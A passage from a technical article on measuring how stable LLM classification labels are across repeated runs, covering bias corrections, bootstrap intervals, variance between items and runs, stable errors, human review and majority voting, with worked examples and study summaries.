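This correction is only approximate, because the more precise terms contain the unknown probabilities (*Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences*, 2023). It also works poorly with many labels and few runs. Hausser and Strimmer (*Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, 2008) compared nine estimators on simulated data with 1,000 categories and found Miller–Madow among the worst in three of four scenarios. Paninski (*Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, 2003) warns that "bias-corrected" estimates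 can still be badly biased and that standard confidence intervals greatly understate their error. Most classification tasks have far fewer than 1,000 labels, but ten runs are still too few for a task with twenty.

The correction can also change which of two items looks less stable. With ten runs, an 8-1-1 split has a lower raw entropy than a 6-4 split (0.92 against 0.97 bits) but a higher corrected entropy (1.07 against 1.04). This cannot happen with five runs, because a split with more distinct labels always has the higher raw entropy. That supports the conclusion of Zhao, who sampled five answers at each step of a chain of reasoning, that the correction would not change whether entropy fell from one step to the next.

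The majority share and vote margin have no equally simple correction. Their bias depends on how close the two leading labels are in probability, which is what the runs are meant to measure.

### What unanimous runs can establish

Neither correction changes the value of zero for an item on which every run agrees, even though the item may be unstable. If an item's two labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, three runs all agree 52% of the time, five runs 33% and ten runs 11%. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance that they all agree below 5%.

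The same arithmetic limits what identical labels can rule out. If the majority label has a probability of 74%, all ten runs will still return it about 5% of the time. Ten identical labels are therefore compatible with up to about a 26% chance that the next run gives a different label. After 30 identical labels, the limit falls to about 10%. For 20 or more runs with identical labels, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

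Safety tests have the same problem when they look for occasional harmful answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates for individual prompts settled after roughly 20 to 50 samples. That is a reasonable guide for common failures, but 50 samples would miss a failure with a probability of 1% about 60% of the time.

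### More items or more runs

A researcher who can afford 1,000 model calls could label 500 items twice, 100 items ten times or 20 items 50 times. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyses this choice for tasks with two labels. The quantity to estimate is one minus the majority share, averaged over all the items that the researcher could have sampled. With N items and K runs, Nowak proves that the average squared error is at most

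1/(8N) + 1/(πK) + 1/(2NK)

The first term comes from having only a sample of items, the second comes from the bias caused by few runs, and the third comes from the remaining noise between runs. Adding items does not reduce the second term. The third term is small, so the bound is lowest when the first two are about equal. For a budget of B calls, this happens at N = √(πB/8) items and K = √(8B/π) runs per item. With 1,000 calls, that is 20 items with 50 runs each.

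This split guards against the worst case, in which the model's answers are evenly divided on every item. Real collections usually contain many stable items, for which using only a few runs causes little bias. In the polarised collection described earlier, the answers never change on 64% of the items and are evenly divided on the other 36%. There, 100 items with ten runs each give a typical error of 0.048, slightly lower than the 0.052 from 20 items with 50 runs each.

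Corrected label variance avoids the bias and changes the answer more. Three runs on each of 333 items give a typical error of 0.016 in both the polarised collection, where the true average is 0.18, and the uniform collection, where every item splits 90% to 10%. Ten runs on each of 100 items give 0.024 in the polarised collection and 0.015 in the uniform one. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for a different measure. For that measure, more items reduce the effect of differences between items, and more repeats reduce one part of the noise between calls. The rest of that noise depends only on the total number of calls.

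Two or three runs on many items are therefore enough to estimate how unstable a model is on average, if the researcher uses corrected label variance or pairwise agreement. Deciding whether one item is stable takes far more runs on that item. Adding runs only to items on which the first three runs disagreed saves money, but it would miss about half of the items with an 80/20 split.

### Uncertainty intervals

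Ten runs on each of 100 items produce 1,000 labels, but those labels are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the population of items. An unusually easy item contributes ten easy labels. The solution is to resample whole items, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten labels of each drawn item together and recalculate the measure.
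3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

Engineers at the job site Indeed tested five versions of the bootstrap on simulated classifications, with accuracy as the measure. With 200 items and five runs, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true single-run accuracy 95.2% of the time. Also resampling the runs within each item raised this to 98.9% but made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary, because that method counts the noise between runs twice. Replacing each item's labels with their majority label gave intervals that never contained the true single-run accuracy, because they describe the accuracy of the majority vote instead. The simulated items differed little in difficulty, which exaggerates the gaps between the methods.

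Treating all runs as independent can make an interval too narrow or too wide, depending on what it is meant to describe. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, mostly at temperature 0.3. For GPT-4.1, treating all 495 results as independent gave an interval 8.6 percentage points wide. Resampling whole problems gave 17.8 points, which is the appropriate width for conclusions about new problems of the same kind. For the average success rate on these 99 problems only, the correct width was 4.1 points, because the problems are fixed and choosing them adds no uncertainty. The items are likewise fixed for a researcher who only wants to know how stable the labels in one finished data set are.

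In *On Measuring Large Language Models Performance with Inferential Statistics*, Fraile-Hernández and Peñas (2025) ran a small Qwen model 30 times on Spanish tweets by diplomats. They pooled the labels from several runs and drew resamples the size of one run. They report that intervals built this way from as few as three runs covered all plausible scores, while conventional intervals covered at most 63% of them, even with eight runs. However, the conventional intervals are for the average score, so they should not be expected to contain most single-run scores. The pooled intervals also allow for a different choice of tweets. All 30 runs used the same tweets, so the pooled intervals are wider than they need to be for predicting the score of another run on those tweets.

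Bootstrapping does not remove the bias that comes from having few runs. With three runs on each of 10,000 items, and two labels equally likely on every run, the bootstrap interval for the average majority share would be about 0.747 to 0.753, which excludes the true value of 0.5.

### Variation between items and between runs

For accuracy, the law of total variance separates the uncertainty that more runs can reduce from the uncertainty that only more items can reduce. Let aᵢ be the chance that a run labels item i correctly, and score each label 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

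variance of a score = variance of aᵢ across items + average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

Correctness varies across items because some are easier than others, and within items because the model can label the same item correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. In the table of five items, the shares of correct labels are 1, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The variance across items is 0.122 and the average variance within items is 0.128, for a total of 0.250. The correction for few runs applies here too. It multiplies the variance within items by 10/9, giving 0.142, and the variance across items falls to 0.107 so that the total stays the same.

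With N items and K runs, the variance of the average accuracy is

(variation between items + variation between runs / K) / N

More items reduce both parts of the variance, while more runs reduce only the part that comes from differences between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

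Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In the same example, for a true-or-false test, temperature 0 makes the model always succeed on questions where its chance of success was above one half and always fail where it was below. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is therefore no more precise than before, and extra runs no longer help.

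In Zhou and colleagues' data, most of the variation was between problems. On average, about 80% of problems had the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to items, so it prioritizes new items over repeated runs when dividing a budget.

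New items may be expensive, though, especially if people have to label them. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs is

K = √(variation between runs / variation between items × cost of an item / cost of a run)

With their typical ratio of 0.28 between the two kinds of variation, five runs per item are best when a new item costs about 88 times as much as a run. For example, the formula gives about five runs if a correct human label costs a dollar and a model call costs one cent. A classification task would need its own ratio, and estimating it requires at least two runs per item.

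Repeating some tasks also helps show how precise a score is. If every task gives the same result in all its runs, one run per task yields the exact score, but nobody can know that without repeating some of them. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, therefore run every task once and a random subset twice. They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming test with 880 tasks, using 1,100 outputs in total, which leaves 220 tasks to repeat. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from spreading the outputs at random over all planned runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

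### Comparing two models

When two models are compared on the same items, variation between runs matters more relative to variation between items. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation between items but not the variation between runs. If a second model had the same chance as the first of being right on each of the five items, the difference between their scores would have no variation between items, but its variation between runs would be 0.284, twice the 0.142 for one model.

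Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons of over 100,000 pairs of models across many tests and found that the noise between runs was usually larger than the noise between items. On the mathematics test MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error due to items was typically less than half of that due to runs. Averaging over runs can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing the two models' results on each problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

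This result does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose 14% limit applies to the score of one model. Which source of noise dominates also depends on temperature. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, Wang found that noise between runs dominated at temperature 0.8 and noise between items at 0.2. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the result may not apply to more subjective classification.

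Indeed's engineers found that the benefit of repeated runs differed greatly between models even within one test. They compared each model's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning on the same mathematics questions. For Gemma 3 12B, 89% of the variance in the difference was between questions, and five runs narrowed the interval by only 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, only 2% of the variance was between questions, and five runs narrowed the interval by 54%. Reasoning raised Gemma's accuracy by 42 points, presumably by helping much more on some questions than on others, but hardly changed Qwen's. The engineers suggest starting with three to five runs and using the results to decide whether to do more.

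The correction for few runs matters especially in paired comparisons, because the variation between items is small and leftover noise between runs can be much larger. With five runs per question on MATH500, Wang's uncorrected estimates had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Checking that runs are independent

These calculations assume that the labels from repeated runs on the same item are independent. Several common features of model services can break this assumption.

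| Problem | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The service or the researcher's own software returns a stored answer | Runs agree too often | Turn off response caching. At temperatures above 0, look for long raw texts that are identical and for unusually fast replies |
| Every run uses the same random seed | Runs agree too often, perhaps always | Record the seed of each request, and repeat a few hundred items with new seeds |
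| One seed covers all items within a run | Labels of different items change together | Give every item and run its own seed |
| Runs made together share the same server load | Agreement may be higher than between runs at different times | Spread the runs over several sessions in a day, and compare agreement within and between sessions |
| Requests go to different providers or hardware | The results mix several systems | Fix the provider where possible and record it |
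| The provider updates the model during the study | Early and late runs disagree too often | Record the version identifier, and repeat a fixed set of control items at the start and end |

Researchers often lack the records for these checks. Zhou and colleagues sent their requests in batches and did not know what order the providers processed them in, so they could not test for changes over time. Engineers at Indeed did not hold the provider constant, so their figures include any differences between providers. Wang found some Llama results more deterministic than expected and suspected faulty settings.

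A more general check is to compare the accuracy of whole runs. If labels vary independently, the variance of accuracy across runs should be about the average variance within items divided by the number of items. A much larger value suggests that something changed many labels at once, such as a shared seed or a model update. With few runs, the check detects only large problems. In Wang's example of 100 items and five runs, the variance estimate from whole-run scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from individual items.

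## What stability says about accuracy

Researchers sometimes check stability by comparing accuracy across repeated runs, but this can hide changes in individual labels, as the multiple-choice tests showed. In one run over the five items in the table, the model may be right only on items 1 and 4, and in the next only on items 1 and 5. Both runs score 40%, but two of the five labels have changed. Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong label replaces another, as when item 5 gets B in one run and C in the next.

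In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B, on three tasks: identifying government websites, assigning sites to ten countries and assigning them to 13 categories. Each task had one version in which the model was given only the web address and another in which it could also visit the site. They ran each model five times on a tenth of each data set, with the temperature at 0. The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.007 for accuracy and 0.008 for any other score. They did not report how many individual labels changed.

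If labels vary independently, the reported standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how many sites switch between right and wrong from one run to another. The largest standard deviation is 0.007, for GPT-OSS-20B on about 778 sites in the country task. By the relation used earlier to check independence, the average variance within items is 0.007² × 778 = 0.038. The chance that a site is right in one of two runs and wrong in the other is twice that, or 7.6%. About 59 sites would switch, while the two scores would typically differ by only about one percentage point. The estimate is probably too high, because a standard deviation calculated from five runs is imprecise and this one is the largest of 20.

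At the other extreme, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on about 317 sites in the government task had a standard deviation of 0.000. One site changing in one run would have raised that to 0.001, so its labels were almost certainly identical in all five runs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, compared individual labels while looking for security flaws in 31,132 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature 0, classified each skill flagged by an automatic scanner as vulnerable or benign. Repeating the classification changed the verdict for 11 of 200 skills. Rewording the prompt changed it for 18, including seven of those 11. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, only about one skill should have appeared in both groups, so some borderline skills seem to be sensitive to any disturbance.

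These changes have little effect on the total. Liu and colleagues estimate that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable, and calculate that this figure would move by about 1.4 percentage points if every unstable verdict flipped. They call this the worst case, but it assumes that verdicts are at least as stable where the model overruled the scanner as elsewhere. A stable total also doesn't help someone decide whether to install one of the 11 skills.

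### Stable errors

The model classifies item 1 correctly in all ten runs and item 2 incorrectly in all ten, but every stability measure gives the two items the same value. An error that recurs in every run is a *stable error*. Detecting one requires a true label or some other outside check.

Domingos's decomposition of error shows how stability and accuracy are related. As before, B is 0 if the majority label is right and 1 if it is wrong, and V′ is one minus the majority share. If the majority label is right, a run is wrong exactly when it departs from that label, so the expected error is V′. If the majority label is wrong and there are only two labels, a run is right exactly when it departs, so the expected error is 1 − V′. In one formula:

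expected error = B + cV′, where c is 1 if the majority label is right and −1 if it is wrong

| Item | Majority label | B | V′ | Effect of instability on error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | right | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | right | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.12 | 0.52 |

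Single-run accuracy is 48%. It would be 60% if the model always gave each item its majority label. Instability on items 4 and 5 lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points, and instability on item 3 raises it by 4. A more stable model is therefore not always more accurate. If item 3 had received A in all ten runs, accuracy would have been 44%.

With three or more labels, a run that departs from a wrong majority label may land on another wrong label. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a longer version of the paper, Domingos proves that c is then the negative of the share of departures that land on the true label. If item 5's true label were B, its two B runs would be right and its two C runs wrong, so the expected error would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Other things being equal, departures are less likely to land on the true label as the number of labels grows, so instability does more net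 harm.

The full formula also allows for uncertain true labels, which matter when competent people disagree. If one coder in ten would label item 4 as B, the model's expected error on that item, measured against a randomly chosen coder, rises from 0.40 to 0.42. If one coder in ten would label item 3 as A, the expected error on item 3 falls from 0.80 to 0.74, because the model's usual label is now sometimes right.

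Stability sets an upper limit on accuracy. No label is more common than the majority label, so the share of an item's runs that are correct cannot exceed its majority share. The average majority share of the five items is 0.80, so single-run accuracy could not have been above 80%. Stability does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, as GPT-4's consistent failures in the code review study showed.

### Errors among stable and unstable answers

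The decomposition doesn't show whether unstable items are wrong more often than stable ones. The entropies in the Boston police study suggested that they are. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured error rates directly in *When Models Hesitate*. They gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the same 130 prompts: 50 arithmetic word problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.7, and the majority answer counted as its final answer.

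| | Final answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five runs agreed | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one run differed | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Unstable answers were wrong much more often than stable ones in this study. A person who checked only the 99 unstable answers, about a fifth of the total, would find 61 of the 101 errors. The other 40 errors were stable, and Arana and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such errors.

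The AUROC of entropy, for which 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is based on only 14 errors and has a 95% interval from 0.514 to 0.768. AUROC varied more between tasks, from 0.963 for the constrained instructions to 0.680 for the word problems and 0.656 for the multiple-choice questions.

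The 0.963 for constrained instructions is weak evidence about classification, because the recorded "answer" was whether the output passed an automatic check. Five passes in a row are therefore right by definition, and anyone with such a check can find the errors without repeated runs. Multiple choice is much closer to ordinary classification, and its 0.656 is similar to the 0.64 to 0.70 that *Unanimously Wrong* found on medical questions.

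Stable errors also make up a larger share of all errors when the constrained instructions are taken out. The models gave 30 wrong answers on those prompts, and an AUROC of 0.963 is possible only if at most two of them were stable. At least 38 of the 40 stable errors must therefore come from the word problems and multiple-choice questions, where the models made 71 errors in all. The method missed more than half of the errors on those two tasks.

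Arana and colleagues suggest that when answers are unstable, users ask again with an instruction to reason step by step. They report that this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%, and to 100% when applied to every prompt. Counting every second attempt as correct would give exactly these results. The figures are weak evidence that the remedy works, since some second attempts should have failed.

### Human review of stable labels

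*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* combines repeated runs with human review. Sam Relins and Daniel Birks searched 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force for signs of the same four vulnerabilities as in the Boston study. They split the longer logs, giving 3,850 segments in total. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 example classifications by GPT-4o-mini. The model first looked for quotations that might indicate the vulnerability. If it found none, the label was "none", and otherwise it rated the evidence as weak, moderate or strong. Running each segment five times for each vulnerability produced 77,000 labels.

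Of the 15,400 majority labels, 13,104 were "none", 1,549 "weak", 84 "moderate" and 663 "strong". Stability differed greatly between them:

- The vast majority of "none" labels were unanimous.
- All five runs agreed on roughly half to two thirds of the "strong" labels, depending on the vulnerability. When they disagreed, the labels were often two or more steps apart, so the model could find strong evidence in one run and none in the next.
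- "Weak" labels were unanimous less often than "strong" ones, but the disagreements were milder.
- "Moderate" labels were the least stable.

Because the model could not reliably separate weak from moderate evidence, the researchers reduced the four labels to three. "No evidence" required at least three votes for "none" and at most one for "strong". "Strong evidence" required at least three votes for "strong" and at most one for "none". Everything else became "uncertain". One reviewer then compared these labels with the text of 250 segments. The table shows how many labels the reviewer upheld.

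| Vulnerability | "No evidence" | "Uncertain" | "Strong evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 |

The "no evidence" labels were correct in over 96% of cases for every vulnerability. The researchers had deliberately included many segments with evidence, which makes it less likely that this figure is high simply because evidence is rare. The reviewer found signs of mental ill health in about a third of the 250 segments. The reviewer upheld only 24% of the "uncertain" labels, but that category doesn't measure instability alone, because it also includes segments that all five runs labelled "weak".

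The "strong" labels for substance misuse are the clearest warning against relying on stability. The reviewer downgraded 13 of the 34 and rejected another five as irrelevant. The researchers had aimed to include about 25 segments per vulnerability with at least four "strong" votes out of five, so roughly half or more of the 18 overturned labels probably had that much agreement. The model's errors included taking a single instance of drug use as a sign of a long-term problem and confusing alcohol with illegal drugs. The model can repeat this kind of misreading in every run.

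Combining five runs therefore did not correct the totals. The combined labels indicated at least some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. Adjusting for the errors found in the review lowered that estimate to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%) and the estimate for homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. The model had often treated any mention of someone being away from home, such as a stay in a hotel or hospital, as evidence of homelessness.

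The review is limited because a single reviewer judged each segment against the model's label and may have been inclined to accept it. Relins and Birks reply that any competent reviewer would catch mistakes such as hotel stays labelled as homelessness. Their argument is convincing for the rejected labels but less so for the downgraded ones, which depend on what a reviewer considers strong evidence.

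Human reviewers who see only unstable items will never discover stable errors, so they should also see a random sample of unanimous items. If 100 of these contain no error, the error rate among unanimous items is probably below about 3%, by the same arithmetic as for runs with identical labels. Sampling each label separately is best, since a pooled sample from the police logs would consist almost entirely of "none" labels and would probably miss the problem with substance misuse.

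### The share of error that varies between runs

If true labels are available, researchers can calculate how much of a model's error is stable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether capable AI systems tend to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split the error on each question into a consistent part, bias², and an inconsistent part, variance. *Error-incoherence* is the inconsistent share of the total:

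error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where both sums run over all questions. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is inconsistent.

In the main version, each run gives a probability for every answer option, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. If y is the correct answer, f the probabilities from one run and f̄ an average over runs, the split is

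average error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term is bias² and the second is variance. To obtain f̄, the researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result to sum to 1.

A version based on squared error, which gave them similar results, is easier to apply to the five items. It writes labels as the same rows of zeros and ones used to derive label variance, so a wrong label is at squared distance 2 from the true one. Item 4 is wrong in 40% of its runs, so its average error is 0.8. The bias² is the squared distance between its label distribution, (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the true label, (1, 0, 0), which is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is the variance, which equals the item's label variance. Summed over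 all five items, the variance is 1.36 and the error is 5.2, so error-incoherence is 1.36 / 5.2 = 26%.

Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise when a model improves. If the model always labelled item 2 correctly, the total error would fall to 3.2 and error-incoherence would rise to 42.5%, even though no item would be less stable.

Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 samples per question, which they found was enough for stable estimates. On the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample. The variance they measured on those tests therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt, and is probably larger than it would be across repeated runs with a fixed prompt.

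The measure was originally called "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper and its blog post switch between the technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. By the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, accepted the point about the broken model and apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post, but defended the paper. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

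The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers found this in every setting when they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* objects that the main experiment, which groups questions by how much the models reasoned about them, does not establish the paper's conclusion. Difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation, because models reason longer about harder questions.

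Hägele and colleagues also divided the samples for each question into those with longer and those with shorter reasoning than the median. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this. Longer reasoning may not be the cause either, since a mistake during a run may make it both longer and less predictable. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning on an item is therefore a reason to suspect that its label is unstable, but not to limit how much a model may reason.

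The findings on model size are weaker. On the general knowledge test MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Error-incoherence, the inconsistent share of the error, fell with size on easy questions. It tended to rise on the hardest ones because the consistent part of the error shrank faster than the inconsistent part, though this trend was noisy.

RobertM argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of three settings show a clear link between greater intelligence and greater incoherence. One is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations. The other uses small models trained to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure. The third setting, the Qwen3 experiment, is the closest to classification, and Sohl-Dickstein describes its result as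 mixed.

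## When a majority vote over runs raises accuracy

The *vote accuracy* is the share of items whose majority label is correct. If the shares in the five-item table are the model's true label probabilities, a vote over very many runs would reach the 60% calculated earlier, compared with 48% for a single run. Smaller votes achieve only part of this gain:

| Item | One run is right | Three-run vote | Five-run vote | 25-run vote | Unlimited runs |
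|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 77% | 98% | 100% |
| Average | 48% | 49% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

A majority vote over three runs takes three times as much compute as a single run and raises accuracy by one percentage point here. As runs are added, accuracy on item 3 falls quickly, while accuracy on item 4 rises slowly because its two labels are close in probability.

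For a decision between two labels, let q be the chance that one run is right on an item. A three-run vote is right if all three runs are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). Together these give

chance that a three-run vote is right = 3q² − 2q³

Subtracting q gives the change in accuracy from voting, q(1 − q)(2q − 1). Voting raises accuracy on items where q is above one half and lowers it where q is below one half, but changes nothing where q is 0, one half or 1. The largest gain is 9.6 percentage points, at a q of about 79%, and the largest loss is the same size, at a q of about 21%.

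With two labels and ties broken at random, adding one more run to an odd number of runs doesn't make the majority vote more accurate. A vote over four runs is exactly as accurate as a vote over three, and a vote over two is no better than a single run.

### What two labelled runs reveal

Nobody knows q for each item in advance. Yi Liu's *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* works out how much just two runs on items with known true labels reveal about vote accuracy. Each item falls into one of three groups: both runs right, both wrong, or one right and one wrong.

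Let a be single-run accuracy, which is the average of q over the items, and let b be the share of items with both runs right, which is the average of q². The accuracy of a three-run vote is 3b minus twice the average of q³. Two runs do not determine the average of q³, but they restrict it. For any number c, the quantities q(q − c)² and (1 − q)(q − c)² cannot be negative, so their averages cannot be either. Choosing the best c in each case gives

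b + 2(a − b)² / (1 − a) ≤ accuracy of a three-run vote ≤ 3b − 2b² / a

These limits are the tightest possible, because for each one there is a collection of items that reaches it. Two models with a single-run accuracy of 80% can have very different limits:

| | Two runs often disagree | Two runs rarely disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65% | 79% |
| One right | 30% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 19% |
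| Accuracy of a three-run vote | 87.5% to 89.4% | 79.1% to 81.0% |
| Accuracy with unlimited runs | 90% to 100% | 78% to 82% |

In the first case, most errors are occasional. The lower limit of 87.5% applies if the model is always right on a fifth of the items and right 75% of the time on the rest. In the second case, nearly all errors are stable, so a vote cannot correct them. A vote would even be slightly less accurate than a single run if the model is always right on 79% of the items and right only 5% of the time on the others, because voting removes the occasional correct answers.

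Two simpler rules follow from the limits. First, a majority vote over three runs is guaranteed to be more accurate than one run if "one right" is more than twice as common as "both wrong", which can happen only when single-run accuracy is above one half. In the table, 30% against 5% meets this condition, but 2% against 19% does not. Second, the three-run vote can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate, because the change on each item is at most q(1 − q), and the average of q(1 − q) is half the share of items with one run right. A disagreement rate of 2% therefore limits the change to one percentage point.

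The first rule is sufficient but not necessary. In a test of Qwen3-14B on 496 arithmetic word problems, the first two runs were both wrong on 32 problems and exactly one was right on 23, so the rule did not guarantee a gain. The share of problems on which most runs were right still rose from 91.9% with one run to 92.7% with nine.

The limits describe the whole population of items, so estimating them from a sample adds uncertainty. To account for this, Liu takes the worst case among all combinations of a and b that are statistically compatible with the sample. The calculation also needs independent runs. When Liu deliberately filled the data with stored copies of earlier answers, the first two runs always agreed. According to the limits, voting should then have changed nothing, but accuracy moved by up to 0.78 points.

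### Tests on yes-or-no questions

Liu tested the method on two tasks. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions ask the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. The models were Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, all small and now dated. Two settings, chosen in advance on separate data, had 6,144 items each and a third run on 1,024 of them:

| | Llama on longer QQP pairs | Phi on QNLI with varied wording |
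|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One right | 37.6% | 28.8% |
| Both wrong | 15.7% | 11.5% |
| Guaranteed gain from three votes | 0.70 points | 0.72 points |
| Observed gain | 3.22 points | 4.65 points |
| 95% interval for the observed gain | 1.70 to 4.75 | 3.38 to 5.93 |

The observed gains are several times the guaranteed gains, as expected, because the guarantee allows for both an unlucky sample and the least favourable set of items.

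However, both settings were unusually noisy. Temperature 2.0 is very high, and in the QNLI setting the software also drew a new wording of the question for every run. Voting recovered some of the accuracy lost to this noise, but removing the noise worked better. With one fixed, direct prompt, a single run scored 84.3% on the same 1,024 items, compared with 81.2% after three votes in the noisy setting.

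A large gain from voting is not a good reason to make a model more random. When Llama's temperature on QQP was raised from 0.2 to 2.0, the effect of a majority vote over five runs went from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 2.57, but single-run accuracy fell from 65.3% to 60.2%. Even with voting, accuracy was about 2.6 points lower at the higher temperature.

At the other extreme, Qwen at temperature 0.2 gave one right and one wrong answer on only 51 of 8,192 QNLI items (0.6%). Allowing for sampling error and for having examined 18 settings, Liu calculates that voting over three runs could raise accuracy by at most 0.46 points, and voting over five runs by at most 0.47. The observed changes were +0.01 and −0.03 points. Voting could remove almost none of this setting's errors because most were repeated, with both answers wrong on 15.5% of items.

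### Rankings that change

Because voting helps some models more than others, it can change which model scores higher. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 points behind Llama at temperature 0.2 with a single run, but 0.37 points ahead with a majority vote over three runs and 1.04 points ahead with five. Anyone who plans to use voting should therefore compare models by their accuracy after voting. This example has little practical importance, though, because Phi-4-mini at temperature 0.2 scored about 83% with a single run, higher than either of those setups with a five-run vote.

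A single lucky run can also change how models rank. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared models' pass/fail decisions on 200 proofs with human grades. In the first run, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the humans on 87.5% of proofs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 86.0%. Averaged over four runs, agreement was 85.1% for GPT-OSS-120B and 88.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaging over runs, without a majority vote, is enough to guard against this kind of reversal.

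Grayzel also took a majority vote of these two models and a third, Gemma-4-31B. On all 1,000 proofs, the vote agreed with the humans 86.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for DeepSeek alone. Unlike a vote over repeated runs of one model, a vote between different models can correct one model's stable errors if the other two don't share them, but weaker models can also outvote the best one.

### Gains that turn into losses

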